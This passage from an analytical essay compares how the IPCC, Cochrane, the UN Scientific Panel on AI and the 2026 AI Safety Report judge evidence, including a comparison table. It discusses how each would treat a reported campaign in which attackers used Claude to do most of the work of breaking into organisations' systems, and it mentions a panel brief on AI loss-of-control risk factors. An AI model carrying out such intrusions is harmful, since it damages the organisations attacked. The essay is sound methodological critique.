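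The panel also cites the 2026 Report twice, as entries 10 and 21. It cites entry 21 for the statement that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than many experts had predicted. A reader who wants the original evidence has to look for it in the 2026 Report. Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the Report and the panel is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

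*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel warns about companies testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. It calls for the panel to publish its method for assessing evidence and to use calibrated confidence language. The criticism of the missing method is fair, but one of the paper's examples, the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, is less convincing. That estimate comes from METR, which isn't a developer, and has a peer-reviewed version.

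A confidence scale would have helped with the panel's passage on jobs. The panel reports that employment of young US workers in AI-exposed occupations fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. It treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. But the US figure covers workers aged 22 to 25 and the Danish study covers a wider range of ages, so the difference may come partly from who the researchers studied. Given this, and because both sources were working papers, the panel could reasonably have labelled its explanation "low confidence".

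The panel's two later briefs also express caution in ordinary words. The first separates what an incident showed from what might happen later, according to its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The second calls the economy-wide productivity gains of frontier models "uncertain", according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel could add a method before its next annual report, which its *Preliminary Report* page says is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

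### The rules compared

| | IPCC | Cochrane | UN panel | The Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Reviewed work first; other reports allowed; blogs refused | Eligible studies, published or not | No published rule found | "High-quality" sources, reviewed or not |
| Screening | Chapter team checks each source; review editors support it | Two people decide independently; reasons for key exclusions | No published method found | Six indicators in the first two editions; no named screener |
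| Marking | No flag required for unreviewed work | Publication details and risk of bias for each study | None | Asterisk for company sources |
| Confidence scale | Confidence and likelihood terms | GRADE, four levels | None found | None found |
| Archiving | Secretariat stores sources that aren't publicly available | Lists of studies; no general public archive of documents | None found | None found |

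In November 2025, Anthropic published a blog post, "Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign", about attackers who had used its model Claude to break into organisations' systems. The UN panel cites the post (384), and the 2026 Report uses Anthropic's finding that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

Under the IPCC's rules, authors could not cite the post because it is a blog. They could cite Anthropic's longer report on the same campaign as an industry report if they could establish that it was sound. That would be difficult because the evidence is in Anthropic's own records. If they did accept the report, it would count as limited evidence because it is a single company's account. The ban on blogs would therefore have changed which document authors could cite, but they would still have had difficulty checking Anthropic's claims.

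Cochrane would exclude the post from a review of whether AI makes cyberattacks more effective, because it describes one campaign and has no comparison group. That would be the right decision for that question. But a government may only want to know whether such an attack has happened. Cochrane's method isn't designed for that kind of question, which one well-documented case can answer.

The UN panel accepted the post as a source, but cites it in a passage about the danger of openly released models, whose developers can't withdraw access after release. Claude is proprietary, and Anthropic was able to ban the attackers' accounts. The post is good evidence that criminals and spies misuse AI, but poor evidence for a risk specific to open models. A rule about source quality would not have prevented this, because the problem is how well the post fits the claim it is cited for.

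The Report's rule also allows the post to be cited, with an asterisk. Naming Anthropic in the text and adding that outsiders could not check its records would have given readers more information than any of the four systems requires.

### What speed explains and what it does not

The Report relies on preprints and company documents mainly because the field moves quickly. The IPCC spends several years on each assessment, and a Cochrane review often takes more than a year. For the physical science volume of its latest assessment, the IPCC accepted papers until 31 January 2021 and published on 9 August, 190 days later. The 2026 Report came out 64 days after its cut-off date. The IPCC's two main rounds of outside review together last at least 14 weeks, so a yearly report could fit them in only by starting its drafts much earlier.

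A full Cochrane search would also be unrealistic for the whole Report. Medical reviewers usually ask one narrow question about similar treatments, whereas the Report covers topics from deepfakes to biological weapons, and its sources use tests whose results are hard to combine. The writers could still run a systematic search for a few of the claims ministers are most likely to repeat.

Several other differences are choices. A confidence scale would require some training and debate but add very little text. For example, the writers could add "limited evidence, low agreement" to the claim about young workers. The UK government's principles already require reports to state where experts agree and disagree, and agreement is one of the two things the IPCC's confidence scale measures.

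The writers could also give one person per chapter the job of checking sources, which the IPCC's review editors partly do, and publish a short list of important rejected sources, as Cochrane does. The IPCC publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies after it accepts a report. The writers could do the same after the Report is published, without delaying it. Company reviewers might be less frank if they knew their comments would be public, but readers could see what changes the companies had asked for.

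Archiving is more urgent for AI than for climate science because the Report cites public pages that companies can edit or delete, such as system cards and product announcements. The IPCC's Secretariat mainly needs to store documents that readers can't otherwise get. Someone could save dated copies of the 17 company documents among the 2026 Report's first 100 references in about half an hour, at two minutes each. Copyright might prevent the Report from publishing the copies, but its Secretariat could keep them and show them to anyone checking a claim.
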